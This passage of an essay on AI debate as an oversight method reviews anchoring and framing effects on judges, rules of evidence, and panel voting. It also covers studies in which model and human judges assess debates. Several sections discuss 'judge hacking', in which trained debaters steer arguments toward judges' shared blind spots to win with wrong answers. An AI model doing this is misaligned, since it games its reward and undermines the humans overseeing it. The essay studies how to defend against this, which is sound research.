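| Canadian trial judges | A reminder of the legal cap on such awards, between about $332,000 and $367,000 | $57,500 (median) | $85,000 (median) |
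| New trial judges in New York | A cap of $750,000 | $100,000 (median) | $250,000 (median) |

Canadian judges already knew that a cap existed and roughly how high it was, so they learned very little from the reminder. It had the most effect when it came from the defendant, whose accurate statement of the law raised the median award from $45,000 to $100,000. Some judges may have inferred that the defendant expected to lose a lot, which would make their mistake a little more understandable.

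Even the unit of measurement affected sentences. Rachlinski and colleagues had American judges sentence a man who had stabbed another customer in a bar. Judges who answered in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while those who answered in months gave the equivalent of 5.5. The order of cases also affected sentences. US military judges gave a manslaughter defendant an average of 8.5 years when they sentenced him first, but 6.7 years when they had just dealt with a minor, unrelated threat case. Judges in Arizona and the Netherlands gave the defendant in a minor case a longer sentence after the manslaughter case, but the order had no clear effect on the manslaughter sentence.

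Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, also found that a street address influenced the numbers that 563 judges gave. A review of many studies, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, found an average anchoring effect on legal decisions of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group. The reviewers saw some signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished.

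Most of these judges were filling in a questionnaire at a conference, and they might take more care in court. But Rachlinski and colleagues cite some evidence from real cases, a study of Maryland judges whose sentences followed miscalculated recommendations. In AI debate, the judge usually chooses between two answers, so a stray number should matter less than it does when a court sets damages. It could matter more when the answer is itself an estimate, or when the judge has to report its confidence.

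### Reviewers who did not anchor

Peer reviewers who keep their scores after the authors respond might be anchored to their first impressions. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial of this in which 108 researchers reviewed a paper. One group scored a flawed version, then received a corrected version and could revise their scores. The other group saw only the corrected version. If reviewers cling to their first scores, the first group should have finished with lower scores.

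The flaw clearly lowered the first group's initial scores for the paper's evaluation section, as intended, but once these reviewers had the corrected version, their scores were no different from the other group's. With 108 people, the trial could have missed a small effect, and reviewers at a real conference may have reasons to resist an author that these volunteers lacked. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reviewers ignore good replies because they stay anchored to their initial scores.

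The results may differ from those of the courtroom experiments because the reviewers learned exactly what had been wrong with the version they first scored. A judge who sees an award from a television show never gets a correction, because the number isn't an error about the case. If so, a debater can undo a bad first impression by showing the error that caused it, but will find it harder to undo an impression that didn't come from a specific error.

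### How lawyers choose a frame

Lawyers choose frames deliberately. In 1989, the US Supreme Court heard Texas's appeal after a state court overturned the conviction of a protester who had burned an American flag. His lawyers presented the case as a matter of political expression, while the state presented it as a matter of keeping the peace and protecting a national symbol. Both frames accurately described what was at stake, and each brought in different precedents.

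In *Supreme Court Litigants and Strategic Framing* (2010), Justin Wedeking studied briefs in 110 prominent cases from the Court's 1979 to 1989 terms. He found that the parties' choices of frame were consistent with lawyers strategically picking the description of the dispute that they expect to help them most. He also found some evidence that framing can improve a party's chances of winning.

This gain is hard to measure because lawyers choose a frame based on the facts, the precedents and the justices' known views, and a strong case may offer better frames. The experiments on philosophers and judges avoid this problem by assigning the wording at random, but their frames are much simpler than those in a Supreme Court brief.

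### Why a rule against lying isn't enough

An honesty rule applies to statements, and a frame can mislead without containing a false one. A fact-checker could check every word of the landlord's sentence and find nothing to correct. To call it misleading, the checker would have to know about the broken heating and think that it mattered, which means forming a view of the whole dispute. Lawyers' duties to disclose material that hurts their case don't solve this problem either, because they mostly concern law rather than facts.

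Framing also weakens the original argument for debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The tenant has no lie to refute. Denying the late payments would be dishonest, and conceding them leaves the landlord's account unchallenged. The tenant has to add other facts or describe the same ones differently. The judge must then decide which description is fairer, which is harder than deciding whether a payment was late.

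A debater can sway a judge in these ways without intending to. If developers reward whichever debater wins, and judges prefer gambles when they read about deaths, training will favour debaters that write about deaths when defending a gamble. Holland and colleagues prove that even a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the judge was shown.

### Exclusion and reply in court

American courts deal with framing partly by keeping some true evidence from the people who decide the facts. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Courts normally admit relevant evidence, but Rule 403 lets a judge exclude it when its value is "substantially outweighed" by dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury.

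In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), for example, Johnny Lynn Old Chief was charged with possessing a gun after a serious criminal conviction. He offered to concede that he had one so that the jury would not hear what it was for. The prosecutor refused and told the jury that it was for an assault causing serious bodily injury. This was true, but the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the concession. The law required only that Old Chief had a conviction of the right kind, and naming the assault could lead jurors to convict him for being violent.

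The other remedy is to let the opponent supply what was left out. Under Rule 106, if one side reads out part of a letter, the other can insist that the jury immediately hear any other part that fairness requires. A lawyer can also call other witnesses or describe the same events differently in closing. This gives the jury more information than exclusion does, but it works only if the opponent notices what is missing.

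Excluding evidence works best when one person screens it and another decides the case. Without a jury, the judge does both, and a figure may already have anchored the judge's thinking by the time the judge rules it inadmissible. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges learned during settlement talks that an injured plaintiff wanted at least $10 million. The instructions reminded these judges that they could not use this information at trial, but they still awarded more than judges who had not heard a figure. Judges who heard that a plaintiff would settle for $175,000 awarded less than those who had not heard a figure.

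### Borrowing the rules of evidence

One proposal for AI debate is to borrow from the rules of evidence, which lawyers have developed over a long history of high-stakes argument. Developers could train debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove anything that breaks the rules from each speech before the final judge reads it. A trial judge sitting alone sees the evidence they exclude and then has to give the verdict. A mediator model would avoid this problem because developers can give the verdict to a separate model or person.

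The main objection is that legislators and courts didn't design these rules only to find the truth. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep a conversation with a lawyer secret even if it would settle the case, because people need to speak freely to their lawyers. Another rule stops a person injured on a staircase from proving negligence by showing that the owner repaired it after the accident. Its main purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs. The designers of an AI debate about whether the stairs were dangerous would have no reason to exclude the repair.

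Supporters can answer that the federal rules list "ascertaining the truth" among their aims, and that courts interpret privileges narrowly, as exceptions. Developers could leave out the rules that protect relationships or encourage good behaviour, and keep those that respond to predictable errors of judgment. But the people who wrote even those rules could have been wrong about what misleads a jury, since nobody can look up the right answer after most trials. They also had jurors in mind, and a language model may have different weaknesses.

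However, developers can test the rules, which courts mostly can't. They could run debates on questions with known answers, remove one type of argument from a random half of them, and keep the rule only if the verdicts in that half are more accurate. A broad standard like Rule 403 would be harder to use than a specific ban, because the mediator has to understand how much a remark bears on the answer to decide whether it is more misleading than useful. A mediator as weak as the judge may remove the decisive fact, while a strong one gains much power over the verdict.

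### Swapping, pairing and restating

Telling judges to think carefully seems to do little, since framing and order swayed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants even when they were told to consider other descriptions and other cases. Changing what the judge reads looks more promising.

The simplest change is to swap the order of the examples or pieces of evidence, as developers can with the speakers, and show the result to a fresh copy of a model judge. A person can't unread Push before judging Switch, so the same test with human judges takes two people. If the verdicts differ, the judgment isn't stable enough to train on, much as Carro and colleagues dropped the questions on which a model's answer changed with the wording. Swapping needs no understanding of the argument, but it doubles the amount of judging and detects only order effects. Testing every order also gets unwieldy as examples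 are added, because three examples have six possible orders and five have 120.

Paired framings deal with wording by giving the judge both descriptions. The judge would read that under programme A 200 of the 800 people will live and 600 will die, so neither debater could present only one. There is some reason to expect this to help, because answers to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second problem were less lopsided after people had seen the opposite wording. But an even split isn't necessarily a correct one, and their participants saw the wordings one after the other, about different disasters. Somebody also has to notice which phrases need a counterpart. The opposing debater has the strongest reason to look for them, so the rules could let each side add an equivalent description next to any phrase it objects to.

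This would not work as well for numbers. In an excerpt from The Volokh Conspiracy, Rachlinski and his co-authors explain that answering one anchor with another isn't effective, because people tend to fix on one of the two. They favor sentencing guidelines and meaningful, reasonable reference points. Similarly, a debate judge who has to give a number could start from the range of answers to comparable questions, if developers have that range from a source other than the debaters.

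Rewriting a speech in neutral language removes its loaded phrases, but the writer still has to choose a wording. For example, a prison sentence has to be expressed in months or years, and judges who see months give shorter sentences. Using one unit throughout would make verdicts more consistent, but it wouldn't show that they are right.

Having a neutral writer restate a case is riskiest when facts are missing. If the writer summarises the tenancy as "rent late in 4 months of 36", the judge gets the landlord's version from a source that seems to have no stake in the outcome. Before the judge reads the summary, the tenant should be able to add that the heating was broken. The landlord should be able to reply that it failed only after the first late payment, if that is true.

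## What judges bring with them, and whether panels do better

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines philosophers arguing before an audience with no view on the question, but real judges usually have one. A person may hold an opinion about the topic or about how much to trust the debaters, and a model may have learned the answer in training. With several judges, one judge's prejudices could cancel out another's, but only if the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

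### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who begin with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that many people know little about. Participants first gave their own view, for example on whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half began with the false view.

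Each participant then chose between two narrower statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the United States paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The second statement is false, but it appeals to someone who thinks such aircraft never existed. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Across five experiments, 507 people took part, and each judged only one debate or consultancy.

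Among the 92 people in the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the rest. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debates did help people tell the two statements apart, since those who began with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than those who began with the right one. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. After consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 switched away from it. The 57.6% accuracy after debate is weaker evidence, because with 92 people it isn't clearly better than guessing, and a group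 that starts below 50% would improve even if debate made everyone answer at random.

After the debate, the researchers gave 89 other people a different question on the same general subject. These people were right 50.6% of the time on the original question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the related one afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that the correction carries over to related questions, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

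In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. Thirty-four people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to about 56% in the mainstream group but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among the sceptics, so debate had no significant advantage over consultancy for them. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% kept it.

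The sceptics began almost as accurate as the others (62.0% compared with 64.2% in the debate sessions), so their general outlook evidently hadn't misled them much on these claims. Carro and colleagues' experiment is therefore the better test of whether debate can correct a false belief, though it used topics people cared less about.

Judges may also have beliefs about the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, along with answers from an early version of GPT-4. After researching the questions online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, the model alone was right 75% of the time, people who consulted it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read one argument for each side were right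 73% of the time. These models are old, but a judge who knows which answer the developer's main model prefers may still be inclined to trust it, so hiding that preference would help.

### What model judges already know

Carro and colleagues also used models as judges. Most of the larger ones could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the researchers ran a second test in which a prompt assigned each model a true or false general belief.

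| Judge | No assigned belief: before and after debate | Assigned belief: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% (significant) | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% (significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5% when it had no assigned belief, which is no better than a coin toss. It also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when that model had a false belief.

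The assigned beliefs are hard to interpret. The prompt told the model to answer from a given point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept its view may only have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues also think that these judges mostly knew the facts already, so debate had little to add. Another problem, which Elasky and colleagues observed in two pairings, is that weak models tend to summarise a critic's claims instead of checking them.

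### Two committees, the same papers

Expert judges disagree a good deal too. In 2014, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%.

A selective conference rejects most submissions, so two committees will agree on many papers even if they choose at random. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but they both accepted only 22, so each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. In total, they disagreed on 43 papers. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 64 and both accepted about 11, so their actual decisions were only about a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

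The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun its review. The organisers also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary. The 2014 reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. When Cortes and Lawrence followed up that year's papers, they found that reviewers' scores did not predict which accepted papers other researchers would cite most.

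Each committee was already a small panel, with several reviewers and a chair. Larger committees would probably disagree less with each other. But two committees can also agree because they share a prejudice, and this experiment can't detect that.

Models have so far been poor judges of research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that human experts agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

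The labels record what experts preferred, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also asked whether the models, like the researchers, could discuss and revise their choices. Still, developers have little reason yet to trust a model to judge debates about research.

### Independent and shared mistakes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three judges is right if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), for a total probability of 64.8%. The probability keeps rising with more judges.

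Now suppose the judges share a weakness. On a fifth of questions, the wrong answer appeals to all of them, and each has a 20% chance of being right. On the other questions, each has a 70% chance of being right. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | Shared weakness, ordinary questions | Shared weakness, trick questions | Shared weakness, all questions |
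|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 10% | 65% |
| 7 | 71% | 87% | 3% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | Over 99% | Under 1% | 80% |

Adding judges removes random mistakes and makes shared ones almost certain. In this example, panels of three and seven do equally well overall in both cases, so a researcher couldn't tell from average accuracy alone that the judges shared a weakness.

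Judge hacking would make matters worse. If trained debaters steered towards the trick questions until these made up three fifths of all questions instead of one fifth, a single judge would be right 40% of the time and a panel of seven only 37%.

Unanimity becomes misleading too. If the judges' mistakes were independent, a unanimous panel of seven would be right 94% of the time. With the shared weakness in the table, it would be right only 61% of the time, because trick questions produce many of the unanimous votes. Panels that split four to three (65%) or five to two (77%) would be right more often. Jewish law has a rule that fits this result. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, the Mishnah, an early rabbinic code, requires a majority of one to acquit but two to convict, and the Talmud adds that if every judge in a capital case votes to convict, the defendant goes free. Commentators have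 given other reasons for the rule, but it is sensible to suspect a court in which no judge sees anything in the defendant's favour.

A judge can make predictable mistakes that other judges don't share. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple rules to the decisions of individual judges in criminal cases. The rules accounted for most of each judge's decisions, but a model of one judge did much worse at predicting another. By this method, two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A defendant who comes before one of these judges alone is subject to that judge's habits, but on a panel, colleagues with different habits could outvote that judge.

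### Appeal judges who sit together

Condorcet assumed that judges vote independently, but appeal judges' votes depend partly on who sits with them. US federal appeals courts assign judges to panels of three more or less at random, so researchers can compare how similar judges vote in different company. Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and colleagues did this in *Are Judges Political?* (2006). In many areas of law, judges appointed by Republican presidents voted more liberally when sitting with two Democratic appointees than with two other Republican appointees. Democratic appointees voted more conservatively when sitting with two Republican appointees. The appointing party of the other two judges often mattered about as much as the judge's own. The other judges made little difference in abortion and death-penalty cases, presumably because judges had firmer convictions about those issues.

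Such influence can be useful. In 1998, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller found that panels with appointees of both parties were more likely to follow an established legal doctrine when it went against the majority's politics. They argue that the lone appointee of the other party can threaten to expose the majority's disregard for the doctrine in a dissent, a published opinion arguing that the decision is wrong.

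Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner reported in 2011 that federal appeals judges dissent in fewer than 3% of cases. They argue that judges often keep quiet about a disagreement because a dissent takes time to write, makes more work for colleagues who must answer it, and rarely attracts citations. Some judges may therefore join a unanimous decision despite having doubts about it.

A published dissent keeps the losing argument available. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the Supreme Court to vote against racial segregation on trains, and lawyers could later use his opinion when they attacked segregation in schools. A panel of AI judges that reports only its vote count loses the minority's reasons. Developers could save those reasons and have someone review the cases where they look strong.

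### Voting and talking

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had judged the same debate, and counted their votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest human result in the study, but it was only two more groups out of 72 than the simple majority got right.

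The researchers drew these groups from people who were individually right about 59% of the time after a debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote among three such people would be right about 63% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so voting helped roughly as much as expected under independence. But groups of three can't rule out a shared weakness, for the reason the table shows.

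Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Other participants read a debate, then talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who deliberated with two models instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be chance. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists confidence weighting, pooling and discussion among its open questions, and cites earlier work in which discussion greatly improved a crowd's accuracy. That work mostly concerned estimates of quantities, where people can settle on a number between their individual guesses.

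Discussion led model judges to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who held the minority view after the debate went on to change their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of this drop came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief.

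The table shows how often an outvoted judge gave way, depending on whether it was right.

| Panel | Outvoted judge was right | Outvoted judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, outvoted judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they had reported more confidence. In the varied panels, they gave way less often. This difference between the panels was statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Discussion also raised the accuracy of the varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%.

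Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive among similar judges, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they also consider that models may commit more strongly to a false belief when a prompt assigns it. The researchers varied the judges by mixing five models and by giving each judge a demographic persona, so nobody can yet say which of the two helped.

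### Whether a varied jury can resist judge hacking

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that UK AISI and Anthropic have both identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of people as a partial remedy. Voudouris also argued for varied juries in a 2026 paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata.

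The earlier example shows why this could work. Suppose seven judges each have a different weakness, and a debater can exploit only one of them in any debate. The targeted judge has a 20% chance of being right, and the other six have a 70% chance each. The majority is right 78% of the time, compared with 3% when all seven share the weakness the debater exploits. Voudouris accepts that a jury can amplify a bias its members share, so the benefit of a panel depends on how much the judges' weaknesses overlap.

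Model judges on the same panel often make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the judges always err together. On one test, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for copies of small Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for copies of stronger MiniMax models. By a standard formula for averaging correlated votes, seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent judges, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.35. Errors were still correlated when panels mixed models from different companies.

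*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes 83 cases in which a specialised grading model made a confident error and three language models also gave verdicts. The median of the three verdicts repeated the error in 82 of them. Some of these errors may really be faults in the answer key, since an answer that every judge gives is sometimes right. But no panel in the study clearly beat its best single member. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from enlarging their model panels from three judges to seven.

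People may make better jurors, because their mistakes seem less alike. But they still share many biases. The "saved" and "die" wordings pushed philosophers and other academics in the same direction, so a jury drawn from both groups would have shifted that way too. Recruiting jurors with different politics or professions helps against prejudices that vary with those traits, but does nothing about the tendency to favor repeated claims.

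The rule for combining votes also matters. *RoPoLL* proves that when a panel averages its members' scores, a single corrupted judge can distort the result without limit, while a more robust average can tolerate corruption in up to half the panel. Weighting votes by confidence is less vulnerable than plain averaging, because confidence has a maximum, but it still gives debaters a reason to focus on making one juror very sure.

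Some of the protection people expect from an opponent may come just as well from extra judging. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up to the 2018 digit experiment, the judge was fixed, and consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate barely beat an ensemble of the same judge looking at different random parts of the image. The opponent's main effect seemed to be stopping the other side from exploiting the judge's errors, and the ensemble did that almost as well.

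None of the panels Carro and colleagues studied faced debaters trained to beat them. Their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results show how panels do on average. A jury meant to prevent judge hacking has to judge correctly on the questions a debater would seek out. Researchers could train one set of debaters against a single judge and another against a varied jury, using questions with known answers, and compare how often each set wins with a wrong answer. Testing both sets on new judges would also show whether the debaters had learned to exploit quirks of the judges they trained against or a weakness that the new judges share.

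## Whether exchanges converge on the truth

A jury or a panel of models can end a debate by voting, but a vote doesn't show that anyone has found the truth. People who hope that argument converges on the truth may mean that the two parties will come to agree, that the judge's verdicts will become more accurate, or that a whole field will come to agree on the right answer. An exchange can achieve one of these without the others. The models in Jiang and colleagues' Disagreement Resolution nearly always agreed in the end, but often on the wrong answer. In most of the 2023 and 2024 experiments on AI debate, researchers assigned the debaters opposite answers, so they never agreed, but judges often did better after hearing them argue.

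### Philosophers and the big questions

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), argued that philosophers as a group have not converged on the truth about the big questions of their field, or not nearly as much as hard scientists have in theirs. These include how the mind is related to the body, whether we have free will and whether there is a god. He counts the questions that people thought were big at the start of a period, because a question that everybody now agrees on would no longer be considered big.

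Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first, which is empirical, is that philosophers have converged less on their big questions than scientists have on theirs. The second is that if philosophers have converged less, they have also converged less on the truth. This second premise would be false if scientists had mostly converged on errors while philosophers had moved slightly towards the truth. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, because scientists are at least as likely as philosophers to be right when they agree.

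His evidence for the empirical premise comes partly from the PhilPapers survey, which he and David Bourget ran in 2009. They sent 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the analytic tradition, and about 47% replied. The table shows six of the questions, reworded. The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer.

| Question | Most popular answer | Other answers |
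|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | Yes (82%) | We can't know (5%); reality is mental (4%) |
| Is there a god? | No (73%) | Yes (15%) |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and we could have it even if earlier causes fixed everything we do (59%) | Yes, but only because they don't (14%); no (12%) |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes (57%) | No (27%) |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes (56%) | No (28%) |
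| Which moral theory is right? | One based on duties (26%) | One based on consequences (24%); one based on virtues (18%) |

On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading answer had less than 60% support. One survey can't show whether agreement has grown, and nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909. As a partial substitute, Chalmers compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. The contrast may partly reflect how the two men chose their problems, since Hilbert was picking targets for research and Russell was introducing general readers to questions that were often centuries old.

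### Why arguments leave both sides standing

Chalmers attributes the difference to the premises each field can argue from. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, and both are extremely hard for anyone in the field to reject. Philosophers can use those too, but they need a further premise to reach a philosophical conclusion, and an opponent can nearly always deny that premise.

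One objection to utilitarianism, which tells us to do whatever produces the most well-being, is that it would have a surgeon kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need. The objection depends on the premise that killing the patient would be wrong. A determined utilitarian can deny that premise, while a more cautious one can accept it and reply that people do the most good in the long run by keeping to a firm rule against killing. In that case, the objection has defeated only a crude version of utilitarianism.

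Chalmers calls the typical result of philosophical argument "sophisticated disagreement". Each side learns what else it has to accept to keep its view, gives up the weak versions and defends better ones. Philosophers agree on some smaller claims, especially negative ones, because a single counterexample can refute a general theory.

He admits that this explanation doesn't go very deep, since we can still ask why philosophers have so few undeniable premises. He considers seven further explanations and thinks each may be partly right. One is that philosophy loses its successes, because questions become part of physics, psychology or logic once people find a reliable method for answering them. Another is that some disputes are verbal, like the one over the two senses of "the iceberg". Some questions may also have no true answer, and people may not be clever enough to answer others.

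How much AI debate could help depends on which of these explanations is right. More capable debaters might make progress on a question that is too hard for people, and Chalmers suggests that artificial minds more intelligent than ours could answer the big questions. Cross-examination might reveal that a dispute is verbal. Neither would help with a question that has no true answer, but a judge told to pick a winner would still pick one.

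### What changed by 2020

The organisers repeated the survey in 2020, and some of the 2009 participants answered again. Among them, support for most answers shifted by less than 2 percentage points relative to rival answers. The largest shift was 5.9 points, towards the view that one should not turn the trolley, which Judith Jarvis Thomson also came to hold. The group's views therefore barely changed overall, but these are net figures, and many individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions.

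Even the standard example of a settled question in philosophy, whether knowledge is justified true belief, looks less settled than philosophers tend to assume. Peter van Inwagen, who thinks philosophers agree on almost nothing, gave the failure of that definition as an example of a negative thesis that most of them accept. In 2020, more than half a century after Gettier's article, 24% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question about the definition accepted it or leaned towards it. Some of them may have meant only that it is roughly right. But if about a quarter of philosophers can accept or lean towards the definition despite Gettier's cases, undeniable premises may be even rarer than Chalmers supposed.

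Optimists reply that agreement on the big questions is the wrong measure of progress. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), Daniel Stoljar argues that a label such as "the mind–body problem" covers different questions in different centuries. He thinks philosophers have solved some of the older ones, and that we overlook this because we call new questions by the old name. Chalmers also grants that philosophers have made a good deal of progress, including new views and better arguments. He allows that 10 to 20% more of them may now hold true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 than did at the time.

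Many philosophers also don't regard agreement on the truth as their main aim. In the 2020 survey, 56% of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. A long dispute that leaves each side with a better theory has increased understanding even if nobody has changed sides. Chalmers thinks philosophers who aim for understanding are settling for less, because most begin by wanting answers. Developers using AI debate can't settle for understanding, because they need a verdict to assign rewards in training.

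### An ideal debate before neutral judges

Van Inwagen also devised a test of whether a philosophical argument succeeds, in *The Problem of Evil* (2006), and it closely resembles AI debate. He reached it by rejecting two stricter tests, as Fischer and Tognazzini describe in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (2007). One requires an argument to convince everyone who understands it, and the other requires it to convert a determined opponent. Van Inwagen thought no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could do either.

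In his own test, a supporter and an opponent of a claim argue before an audience that has no opinion on it and doesn't think either side more likely to be right. Everybody is highly intelligent, wants the truth and has unlimited time. The argument succeeds if the supporter can use it to convince the audience of the claim. The opponent doesn't have to prove the claim false and, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, wins if the audience returns the Scottish verdict of "not proven".

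In van Inwagen's debate, as in AI debate, the debaters try to convince a third party rather than each other, so a debater may use a premise the opponent rejects if the audience finds it plausible. But van Inwagen's audience is as able as the debaters and has unlimited time to think, while the judge in an AI debate is weaker than the debaters and has little time.

Van Inwagen concludes that no known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis could convince an ideal audience in an ideal debate. He has never seen such a debate, so he relies on real ones. If some argument could convince an ideal audience, he reasons, far more philosophers would probably accept its conclusion than now accept any substantive thesis. Chalmers replies that real people are too far from ideal for their disagreements to establish van Inwagen's conclusion.

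Fischer and Tognazzini like the idea of a neutral audience but think van Inwagen's test is still too strict. He criticized stricter tests because no argument could pass them, but no argument passes his own test either. Fischer and Tognazzini suggest that an argument could count as a success if it makes the audience more inclined to accept the claim. Suppose an audience that starts at 50% moves to 65% after hearing the opponent's best reply. Van Inwagen would accept an argument that left the audience thinking the claim very probable, but 65% falls short of that, so he would call this one a failure. It could be a success on Fischer and Tognazzini's test.

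Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, finds two gaps in van Inwagen's test. First, he never says how strong the evidence must be to convince the audience. He often compares the audience to a criminal jury, which suggests proof beyond reasonable doubt, but juries need that strict standard because they decide whether to punish somebody. An argument that philosophers must always meet that standard would almost certainly fail to meet it. Second, he assumes that all the ideal judges would respond the same way, but intelligent and fair judges might still have different intuitions about cases.

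Hanna proposes that an argument succeeds if enough of the ideal audience would find that it meets the appropriate standard. The appropriate standard is the weakest one that would let the argument give people knowledge of its conclusion, if the conclusion is true. He leans towards a standard between "more likely than not" and "substantially more likely than not", and leaves open how much of the audience is enough. On this view, a thesis that 70% of philosophers accept may well have a successful argument behind it, and the fact that the other 30% don't accept it doesn't show otherwise.

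Designers of AI debate must also decide how sure a judge must be and what to do when equally good judges differ. They can expect judges to reach verdicts even on questions that divide philosophers. Chalmers points out that an argument may persuade someone who is undecided even if opponents can deny one of its premises, and debate judges are often undecided. Such a judge's verdict is therefore weak evidence that the question is settled or that a more capable judge would decide the same way.

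### What simulated debaters need in order to agree

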